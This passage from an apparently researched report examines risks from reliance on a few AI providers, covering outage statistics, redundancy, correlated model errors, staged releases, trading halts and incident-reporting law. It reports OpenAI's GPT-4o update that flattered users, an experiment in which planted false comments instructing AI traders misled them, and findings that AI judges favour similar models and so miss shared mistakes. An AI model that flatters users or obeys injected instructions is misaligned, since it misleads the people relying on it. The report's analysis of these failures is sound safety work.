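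A flaw of this kind does no harm until someone exploits it. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Much of the visible disruption in those first days therefore came from precautions. Keeping the flaws secret until the fixes were ready would have made some of those precautions unnecessary.

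The same set of fixes worked for every affected site, but each site's operator had to install it. Automatic installation would have fixed the sites faster, but it speeds up bad updates too, which is how CrowdStrike's faulty file spread so widely in 78 minutes.

### Counting the bad days

A few famous incidents cannot show whether AI services are becoming less dependable. The network-testing company Ookla tried to measure this with reports from Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results, which cover the United States from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a day as severely disrupted if a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period.

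The number of such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. Ookla counted a date twice if two services had a bad day, so the maximum for the 2026 quarter was 360.

Much of the increase may reflect Claude's growth. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, a period that covers about 195 of the study's 471 days, so its median day had fewer reports than about 85% of the days after mid-July. As more people used Claude, ordinary faults could produce ten times the median number of reports even if the service had become no less reliable. Bad days at the other three services combined rose much less, from at most 6 to 12.

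Comparing each service with itself also hides the scale of a failure. ChatGPT had only two severe days in the first quarter of 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most user reports for any AI service in the whole study, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000. Because ChatGPT's median is high, a failure that cuts off millions of its users may not count as severe, while a much smaller failure at a newer service does. User reports also rise when the news covers an outage, and they rarely capture wrong answers that nobody recognises as wrong. Such a count can miss faults like the one in GPT-4o.

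Ookla's figures are therefore decent evidence that disruption became more common, but they don't reliably show by how much. They also show that AI users are affected when the cloud companies hosting their services have faults, as Amazon did on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft did nine days later.

### How official and academic bodies judge the dependence

Financial authorities worry most about many institutions relying on the same few suppliers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises a paper on this that the European Central Bank published on 18 November 2026. The paper finds that banks and asset managers can share a risk if the same companies supply their models and cloud services, even though they use AI for tasks as different as scoring loans and managing investments. It adds that a bank may be exposed through its borrowers, whose businesses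 AI is changing. The paper calls for stronger oversight of critical suppliers and better data on AI use. The surveys it relies on differ in their definitions and questions, so adding up their results would not show how dependent the financial system is.

A year earlier, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They wrote it for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Besides the concentration of suppliers, they worry that similar models will lead firms to act alike, that AI acts very fast, and that people trust it too much. Their remedies include better circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, whatever the cause, and rules that give AI's providers and users a financial stake in its safety.

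The University of St. Gallen and the insurer Zurich warn that hidden shared weaknesses are a concern beyond finance too. They matter particularly to insurers, because a company that insures a thousand firms can pay for scattered failures out of its premiums, but a single failure that hits all thousand on one day could exhaust its reserves. The outage of 3 September may be an example of such a hidden link, since few of Claude's customers can have thought of Grok's owner as one of their suppliers.

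In a January 2024 paper, Pendleton and colleagues examined the risks of relying on a few massive cloud companies. They now write that several large outages have since demonstrated those risks. They also compare AI with the internet in the 1990s, when power and water companies began to connect their systems to it. Those companies have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Their most useful point is that precautions are affordable now but may become too costly once utilities have built their operations around AI. This point does not depend on how bad past outages were. The withdrawal of a three-day-old model supports it, because customers who have barely started to use a system can still do without it.

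These bodies agree on the dependence and can observe how many firms use the same supplier. Their agreement does not measure the danger, because they cannot observe how often that supplier will fail in a way its customers cannot survive.

### From recoverable failures to worse ones

In each of these cases, one fault reached very many people, or could have, but one correction could usually reach them too. The argument for limits tends to leave out this advantage of concentration. OpenAI replaced a flattering model with an older version for hundreds of millions of people in a day. If ten thousand firms had each run their own copy, some might still be using the flattering one. But a correction helps only if it can be delivered the way the fault was. CrowdStrike's could not, because the faulty update had disabled the machines that needed the correction.

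All of the services came back, so none of these failures was irrecoverable overall. Some people may still have suffered permanent harm, for example from a missed operation or a ruined friendship. As with the near misses in the American nuclear forces, people can credit these recoveries to either sound engineering or luck.

Estimating the frequency of rare large failures from common small ones depends heavily on an unknown number. Suppose the frequency of outages larger than size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵏ, as it is for some kinds of disaster, and outages above a certain size happen once a year. If *k* is 1, outages above a thousand times that size happen once in a thousand years. If *k* is 2, they happen once in a million years, and if *k* is 0.5, about once in 32 years. A few famous incidents are too little evidence to show which value is right. The formula also may not hold for the largest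 failures, since some of the simulated power grids described earlier had either tiny blackouts or enormous ones.

These cases show what can go wrong better than they show how often it will. CrowdStrike's customers could not receive the correction automatically. On 3 September the obvious substitutes failed at the same time, and in April 2025 hundreds of millions of people used a faulty model for days while it appeared to work. A far worse failure could combine all three conditions in a model with authority to move money or switch off power. The record contains no example of that combination but does not rule it out. The three conditions may seldom occur together, because some failures are too obvious to stay hidden. If a model cut off a city's electricity, for instance, the fault would not go unnoticed for four days.

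## Redundancy and whether AI systems fail independently

Premise 4 of the argument for limits is that other safeguards do not close the gap. The most obvious safeguard is redundancy, a second system that can do the work if the first fails. A company that paid for both ChatGPT and Claude had such a backup, but for part of the morning of 3 September 2026 neither service worked properly. How often a company should expect both to fail at once depends on whether AI systems fail independently.

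### The arithmetic of a backup

Some backups run all the time, like an airliner's extra engines, while others start only when needed, like a hospital's emergency generator. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the modern theory of redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave, which could make the whole system more reliable than any of its parts.

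Suppose that each of three machines gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are, which has a probability of

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so voting makes errors more than thirty times rarer. Voting makes no difference if *p* is 50%, and it makes errors more common if *p* is higher.

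A backup that takes over when the main system stops is simpler, because the service fails only if both do. If each independently fails once in 10,000 uses, they fail together once in 100 million. Downer explains that this calculation appealed to engineers and regulators as a way to prove reliability as well as improve it. Testers can show that a part fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, but they can rarely run the 300 million trials needed to show a rate of one in 100 million. Multiplying the failure rates of two tested parts seems to make those trials unnecessary.

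But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of each system's failures come from a cause that strikes both, so that the common-cause share β is 0.05. The chance that both fail is then

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]² = 0.000005 + 0.000000009

This is about one in 200,000, or 500 times the rate if the systems failed independently. The backup is still worth having, because the service fails a twentieth as often as a single system would. But, as in the splitting model, adding more systems exposed to the same cause would barely help.

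Testers cannot easily check whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is very high. To confirm that two systems fail together only once in 100 million uses, testers would have to run both 300 million times, which is the test that multiplying their separate failure rates was supposed to avoid.

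### How backups fail together

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. The industry had considered the failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided down out of the ash, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

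In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps, power and fluid, so none depended on another, but all three were within reach of the same fragments. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and saved some of those on board.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight in 1996, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software on the same data, and they shut down within milliseconds of each other when the software produced a number too large for it to handle. The rocket then broke up. A hospital that keeps a second copy of its AI model in another city faces a similar risk. The second copy protects it against a fire in the first data centre, but if both copies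 receive a faulty update that drops minus signs, both will misread the same blood test.

Something must also decide when to use the backup. In January 1989 one engine of a British Midland 737 failed, and the crew shut down the working one instead. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Duplicating the switching mechanism doesn't solve this problem, because another mechanism would then have to choose between the two. Such mechanisms "just have to work correctly", according to a report to the US aviation regulator that Downer quotes.

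A system that switches to a backup also has to detect the failure. In 2005 a sensor failed on a Boeing 777 that had just left Perth, Australia, and the aircraft pitched upwards without warning. The sensor had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken sensor would produce no voltage, and this one produced a high voltage. Many companies could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that a failing model will stop answering. A program that changes provider only when the first one stops answering would not have switched during the four days in April 2025 when GPT-4o flattered its users, because GPT-4o kept answering.

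Idle backups can break without anyone noticing. The Boeing 737's rudder control had a second valve slide that the system rarely used, and the US regulator warned in 1995 that this slide could fail undetected and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster. An AI backup can also stop working unnoticed if a password expires or the backup provider changes its software.

Adding backups can make a system more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines each have a 10% chance of failing on a flight, with 10% of those failures being explosions that destroy the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines almost eliminate the risk that all of them stop but nearly double the risk of an explosion. Boeing used this reasoning, with more realistic numbers, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than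 it would be with four.

The same calculation applies to AI agents with authority to act. If a power company lets either of two agents open its circuit breakers, so that one can take over from the other, it is better protected against an agent stopping but worse protected against an agent opening a breaker by mistake. Requiring both agents to agree makes mistaken openings rarer, but then nobody can open the breaker in time if either agent stops. Redundancy therefore works better for systems whose main danger is stopping than for systems whose main danger is doing something wrong.

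Separate systems can fail together if the same people work on them. The same mechanics once serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left the oil seals out of each one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. Few companies are likely to be as careful with AI, and the same engineer may well write the instructions for both the main model and its backup.

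People can also take more risks because they have a backup. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters were unreliable, but each had a second seal behind it. Leveson and colleagues argue that the second seal made managers overconfident about launching Challenger in cold weather, when the first seal failed and led the second to fail too. They say redundancy works well against random failures of parts but not against design errors.

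### Programs written separately

The usual remedy for shared design errors is to have separate teams build each version in their own way. In software this is called N-version programming, and it assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. Nancy Leveson, who later criticised Perrow's theory, tested this assumption with John Knight, and they published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

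Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program without consulting each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and they then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

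But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and in their first analysis every shared fault involved students from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in theory, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

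Knight and Leveson drew limited conclusions from their test of one small program. They wrote that multiple versions might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Eighty-seven pairs of programs from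 different agent systems failed on exactly the same tests. In the most common mistake, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. This gain is less general than it looks, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The trios that failed at all did so about 416 times on average and never more than 419, so most of the remaining failures probably came from one cluster of shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues studied faults in finished programs, so their results do not show how often AI services go down together.

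### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Most customers use AI models to answer questions and make judgements, and different models can get these wrong together too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 others. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, against 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time in the second, against 13%.

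Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend by another method. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, both are right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as

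κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

where *c*ₒ is how often the models agree and *c*ₑ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models, and 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

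Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore expect the checker to miss some mistakes it would have made itself.

These figures may overstate how much the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would choose the same one more often than expected by chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, because they would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This would affect accurate models most and could explain part of the trend. Both studies also relied on multiple-choice questions and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

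*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 more recent models from 21 providers. All of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but this partly reflects lucky guesses. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model failed on the same 10, so no vote or selection among the models could have produced a right answer to them.

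Chen also proves that comparing models in pairs cannot show how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. They might all miss the first question and then each miss a different one of the others. Alternatively, each pair might miss a different question together, and all three might get the fourth right. In both cases any two models share exactly one miss, but all three fail together on one question in the first case and on none in the second. A buyer who wants to know whether three providers are safer than two has to test all three on the same questions.

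A majority vote among AI models is often less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known in advance which one. Chen likewise found that adding weaker models to a strong one usually lowered its accuracy. Mixing models of similar quality did about 3 percentage points better than asking the best model several times. Choosing models for their diversity may help a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

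To show how shared errors could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have picked the same quarter. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, but still left far more applicants without interviews than independent judgement would have. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured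 could choose among many offers.

### AI traders in a simulated market

Markets are a natural place to look for harm from shared judgement, because everyone's trades move the same price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each AI trader's behaviour into two parts. The first, which they call corrective, is its response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. For example, if a share worth $120 trades at $100, the trader buys, which moves the price towards $120. The other part is its response to everything else, such as recent trends or analysts' opinions.

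If these other responses are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, some of their effect remains however many traders there are. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's non-corrective behaviour, ρ the average correlation between two traders, and *N* the number of traders. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but the second does not depend on *N*. It sets a floor of ρσ², much as the shared cause did in the calculation with β.

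To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' views, and averaged five responses to each. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these values:

| Number of models | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
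|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 |

Two models therefore achieve about half of the improvement that any number could, and eight achieve nearly all of it.

More capable models were more strongly correlated with each other. Capability, measured by general tests unrelated to finance, explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Whether two models came from the same provider did not predict their correlation. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

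The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 21 independent observations. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three pairs can have shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models. Non-corrective behaviour is also not the same as error. Two capable models may react alike to an analyst's report because both have understood it.

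Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for a single asset, alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the researchers measured how far the price strayed from it. They tested three models separately, with five runs for each setting. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. Similar behaviour does no harm here when the information is sound, because the AI traders all push the price in the right direction.

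In the last experiment, every AI trader read eight comments per round containing the false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. Pricing errors now grew as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the errors were five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% without the false comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

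The experiment had only three runs for each setting, and a real market has many assets and traders who learn from their losses. A more important limit for redundancy is that all the AI traders in a given market ran on the same model. The experiment shows that false information can mislead traders that share a model, but it did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted. Ross and colleagues expect that it would not, because every model would have read the same comments. If they are right, traders need different sources of information more than they need different models.

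### What a second provider protects against

A second provider is most useful against outages. Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If 5% of each one's outages come from a shared cause, that rises to about five hours, which is still far less than 88. Customers can reduce this overlap by choosing providers that use different data centres, cloud companies and networks, though the outage of 3 September showed that it can be hard to find out which ones a provider uses.

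A second provider also protects against faults that one company introduces by itself. The update that dropped minus signs reached only one provider's customers, and another provider's model would probably have read the blood results correctly. The hospital would have noticed the error if it had sent each result to both models and compared the answers.

Comparing models works even if nobody knows which one is right, as long as there is a safe option when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the lights red. The Airbus A310 disconnected the automatic control of its flaps and slats when two programs disagreed, because the crew could land without it. A bank whose models disagree about a payment can hold it overnight. A hospital has no such safe default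 for a patient who needs treatment within the hour, so someone has to settle the disagreement quickly.

A second model gives less protection against misconceptions that both models share. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 5%. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, comparing their answers misses errors in 3% of cases. Fully independent models with the same error rate, choosing at random among three wrong answers, would miss errors in about 0.3%. The second model still catches 70% of the first model's errors, but the two disagree in 12% of cases, which someone has to resolve. The 5% is illustrative, and a hospital would have to measure its own figure.

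Redundancy is therefore a better reply to premise 4 for outages and faulty updates than for errors of judgement. It also protects a customer who can afford two providers more than it protects society as a whole, because if most hospitals choose the same two, a fault that affects both will still affect most hospitals.

### Backups of a different kind

Engineers can make shared failures rarer by giving the backup different information as well as a different design. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer calls this functional diversity, and warns that a storm or damp could still affect several instruments at once. The power company in the example could do the same. A line that exports electricity at one end must import it at the other, so the reading from a meter at the far end would not match the output of a model that had lost a minus sign.

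Simple software can provide another check. A short program could compare each number in the model's report with the number the laboratory machine produced, and alert someone if the signs differed. It would not share errors the model learned from its training text, and engineers could test it thoroughly. But it could catch only the errors its programmer had thought of. It could not evaluate whether a proposed treatment was wise, or replace the model if the model failed completely.

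Trained people can do much more of that work, and they can improvise. One NASA engineer described the astronaut as "a redundant component" of the Apollo spacecraft, and the crew of Apollo 13 got home partly by rebuilding equipment with what they had on board. People are much worse at watching a reliable machine for a rare fault. They get bored and lose practice, and when an emergency comes they may have more to do than they can manage. Two people may also check less carefully than one because each expects the other to catch any mistake, a problem Scott Sagan called "social shirking".

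People stay in practice only if they do some of the work themselves, which costs money every day. Suppose a hospital group processes 2,000 laboratory results a day and has its staff read 100 of them without the model. It gives up about a twentieth of the labour that the model saves. In return, its staff keep their skills and may discover a fault early by comparing their readings with the model's. But when the model fails, even if the staff read four times as many results as usual, they will reach only a fifth of the 2,000, so the group has to decide in advance which patients come first.

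This is one reason to back up only the most important functions. Knight and Leveson expected software projects to do the same, because few could afford to build everything two or three times. A hospital might keep people ready to read urgent blood tests if its AI system failed, and let shift planning wait.

A hospital that spends money on this readiness has higher costs than a neighbour that avoids the expense and hopes to borrow its staff in an emergency. But if both hospitals rely on the same provider, a failure there will leave them needing the same few people at the same time.

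## Monitoring and whether a failure can be stopped in time

Monitoring, another of the safeguards in premise 4, can replace a limit only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the loss is irrecoverable

Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment the fault begins, and a delay at any step can mean the condition isn't met. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within 78 minutes, but repairing the crashed computers took days.

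The condition has to hold almost every time, so a good average is not enough. Suppose a team stops 95 faults in 100 within an hour but takes a day to stop the other five because they begin on holiday weekends. Its average is about two hours. If losses become irrecoverable after 12 hours, the team looks fast enough on average but is too late for five faults in every 100.

### Slow, fast and delayed failures

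A slow failure leaves time to act, but people may never notice it. Suppose a model that reads scans loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy a month as patients and equipment change. An alarm that sounds when accuracy drops a full point from the previous month would stay silent while accuracy fell almost ten points in four years. If the alarm instead compared each month with the first, it would sound after five months.

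Lost skill is harder to recover than lost accuracy. If training someone to read blood tests by hand takes three years, and the last people who can teach it will retire in two, the hospital needed to start training a replacement a year ago, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

Some failures are too fast for people to stop. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine a power company whose software switches plants on and off according to predicted prices. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. Within seconds, the software shuts down several large plants, which blacks out the region. Reacting faster would not have helped the engineer much, but if the plants had waited ten minutes before obeying such an order, the engineer could have removed the data first.

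In a delayed failure, the harm appears long after the cause. Arnold and Toner also imagine an app that checks photographs for skin cancer, which its developer tested mainly on people in northern Europe. Millions of Americans use it. Because the app works badly on dark skin, late-stage cancer rises sharply among Black patients, with hundreds of deaths. Researchers notice the rise a few years after the app's release.

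Other flaws appear only when nearly everyone has adopted the system. A navigation app can safely send 1% of drivers down a quiet side street, but the street will jam if it sends everyone that way. Similarly, the model that wrongly refuses loans does little harm while only 1% of lenders use it. Five years of monitoring at 1% of the market would reveal neither problem.

### Releasing an update in stages

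In a staged release, a provider first sends an update to a small group of users and leaves everyone else on the old version. It compares the two groups on measures it chose beforehand, such as crashes and complaints. If the new version does no worse for a set time, the provider extends it to perhaps 10% of users, then half, then all. Otherwise, the provider stops the release and returns those users to the old version.

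Suppose a billion people use a service every six hours, and the provider notices a fault six hours after releasing an update. By then the fault has reached a billion people if the provider sent the update to everyone, or ten million if it started with 1% of them.

This assumes that the provider notices equally fast in both cases. If it waits for a fixed number of complaints, a group one-hundredth the size will take a hundred times as long to produce them, or 25 days instead of six hours. By then, the staged release will have caused about as many errors as a full release. Staging limits the errors if the provider compares complaint rates instead. Suppose one user in a thousand normally complains within six hours, and the fault doubles that rate. In a group of 100,000, complaints rise from about 100 to 200, far more than the chance variation of about ten. The first stage could therefore be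 much smaller than 1%.

Staging misses several kinds of fault:

- **Rare faults.** A fault that affects one user in ten million will affect about one person in the first 1%, and there is a 37% chance that it will affect nobody. After full release it will affect about a hundred.
- **Faults that depend on unusual conditions.** In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake for human faces and updates them all at once. The taxis then brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements and cause thousands of collisions. A trial in a city without those advertisements would have found nothing wrong. A random sample of taxis from every city would probably have revealed the fault, but no sample can include next summer's heat wave.
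- **Faults that users like.** OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well in a small trial.
- **Faults that need wide adoption,** like the jammed side street.

Staging also delays good updates. If an update restores the missing minus signs, the 99% of hospitals outside the first stage keep misreading blood tests until they receive it.

Returning users to the old version is called a rollback. The provider has to keep that version ready, with enough computers to run it, and make sure it can read any records the new version has created. A rollback does not undo what the faulty version did. A hospital cannot cancel a dose that a patient has already taken, but some industries can reverse mistakes. In March 2020, American options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after trading should have stopped. They could do this because they had records of the trades and existing rules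 for cancelling obvious errors.

### Automatic halts and the Flash Crash

An automatic halt stops a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. People choose the measurement, the threshold and the restart procedure in advance, so deciding to stop takes almost no time. Stock exchanges have used such halts since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in one day.

By 2010, trading was supposed to halt if the Dow fell 10% from the previous day's close. On 6 May, in the Flash Crash, prices plunged between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, so trading continued, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The Dow's fall also didn't show how far some securities dropped.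 About 14% of securities lost more than a tenth of their 2:40 p.m. price, and some sold for one cent.

Another halt did take effect that afternoon. After a rapid fall of 5%, software at the futures exchange CME paused trading for five seconds in a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. CME Group testified that the contract then stopped falling, while shares, which had no such pause, continued to drop. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and the price might have turned anyway, but the contrast is some evidence that the pause helped. The pause also worked without anyone knowing the cause of the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' full findings to 30 September, almost five months later.

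Regulators then approved halts for individual shares and stricter rules for the whole market. Since 2012, the market-wide rules have stopped trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 when it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. A 7% fall stopped trading four times in March 2020, once just one second after the market opened.

The Working Group, made up of exchanges with advisers from trading firms, concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The index fell further after all four, but prices became steadier and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. These results do not show what would have happened without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison method designed to isolate the halts' effect. It finds that prices swung more just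 after trading resumed, but people bought more of the hardest-hit shares and the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

The same events show how long even well-prepared people take to stop trading. CME's staff had to halt its futures by hand. They were on a conference call with the other exchanges before each threshold was reached, but they still took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

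Halts can also make a panic worse. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a theoretical market with a halt rule to one without. With the rule, prices swung more sharply as they neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the team's analysis of market data supported the model. However, the Working Group found no such effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020, and the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders had held back just before the halts.

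The design of the halts may explain some of this disagreement. In October 1997, an American halt ended at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the market had fallen to a second threshold, which closed it for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together and may have added to the selling. China's halts of January 2016 failed to stabilise its market and increased volatility, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. An American advisory committee cited evidence that Chinese investors had rushed to sell before the market closed.

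Separate safeguards can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, safeguards in New York delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those share prices to guide investors, the funds' own prices plunged, which set off 1,278 more halts.

An AI system could have similar rules. A power company could block its agent from opening more than two circuit breakers in ten minutes, and a bank could freeze its agents' payments if they reached three times the usual hourly total. Neither rule requires anyone to know what has gone wrong. But a limit on the number of actions would not catch a dropped minus sign, because the laboratory would still send out the usual number of results.

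### Reasons the system might keep running

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Suppose a hospital group processes 2,000 blood tests a day, its model misreads one in 10,000, and a monitor flags 99% of the wrong readings and 1% of the right ones. In five days, the staff will see about 100 false alarms and one real one, and they may soon dismiss every alarm. A faulty update that spoils hundreds of results at once would stand out, so this problem is worst for rare or gradual faults. High-reliability organizations train people to investigate small oddities, but an AI company also has to be willing to delay a release because of them, which OpenAI did not do with the flattering model.

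Operators who believe an alarm may still not dare to switch the system off. Suppose a shutdown does *C* units of harm and an unchecked fault does *L*. An operator who puts the probability of a real fault at *p* should shut the system down if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, a probability just over 10% is enough. If staff forget how to work without the system, *C* might rise to 50, and the operator should then wait until a fault is more likely than not, which uses up the time that monitoring was supposed to save.

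This is the most serious objection to relying on monitoring, because greater dependence on a system makes both its failure and its shutdown more harmful. A trading halt is less disruptive, since most investors can wait 15 minutes. A hospital could reduce the harm of a shutdown by removing the model's permission to order drugs while still letting it read results, or by returning to the previous version. It has to prepare these options in advance.

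An AI monitor may also share the errors of the model it checks, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Stock exchanges have a simpler version of this problem because every market-wide trading halt depends on the S&P 500 index. The Working Group recommended that a separate organization also calculate the index. For a medical model, patient recovery is the most independent evidence, but it takes the longest to become available.

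### What the law requires

American laws on advanced AI rely mainly on reports and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting*. Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

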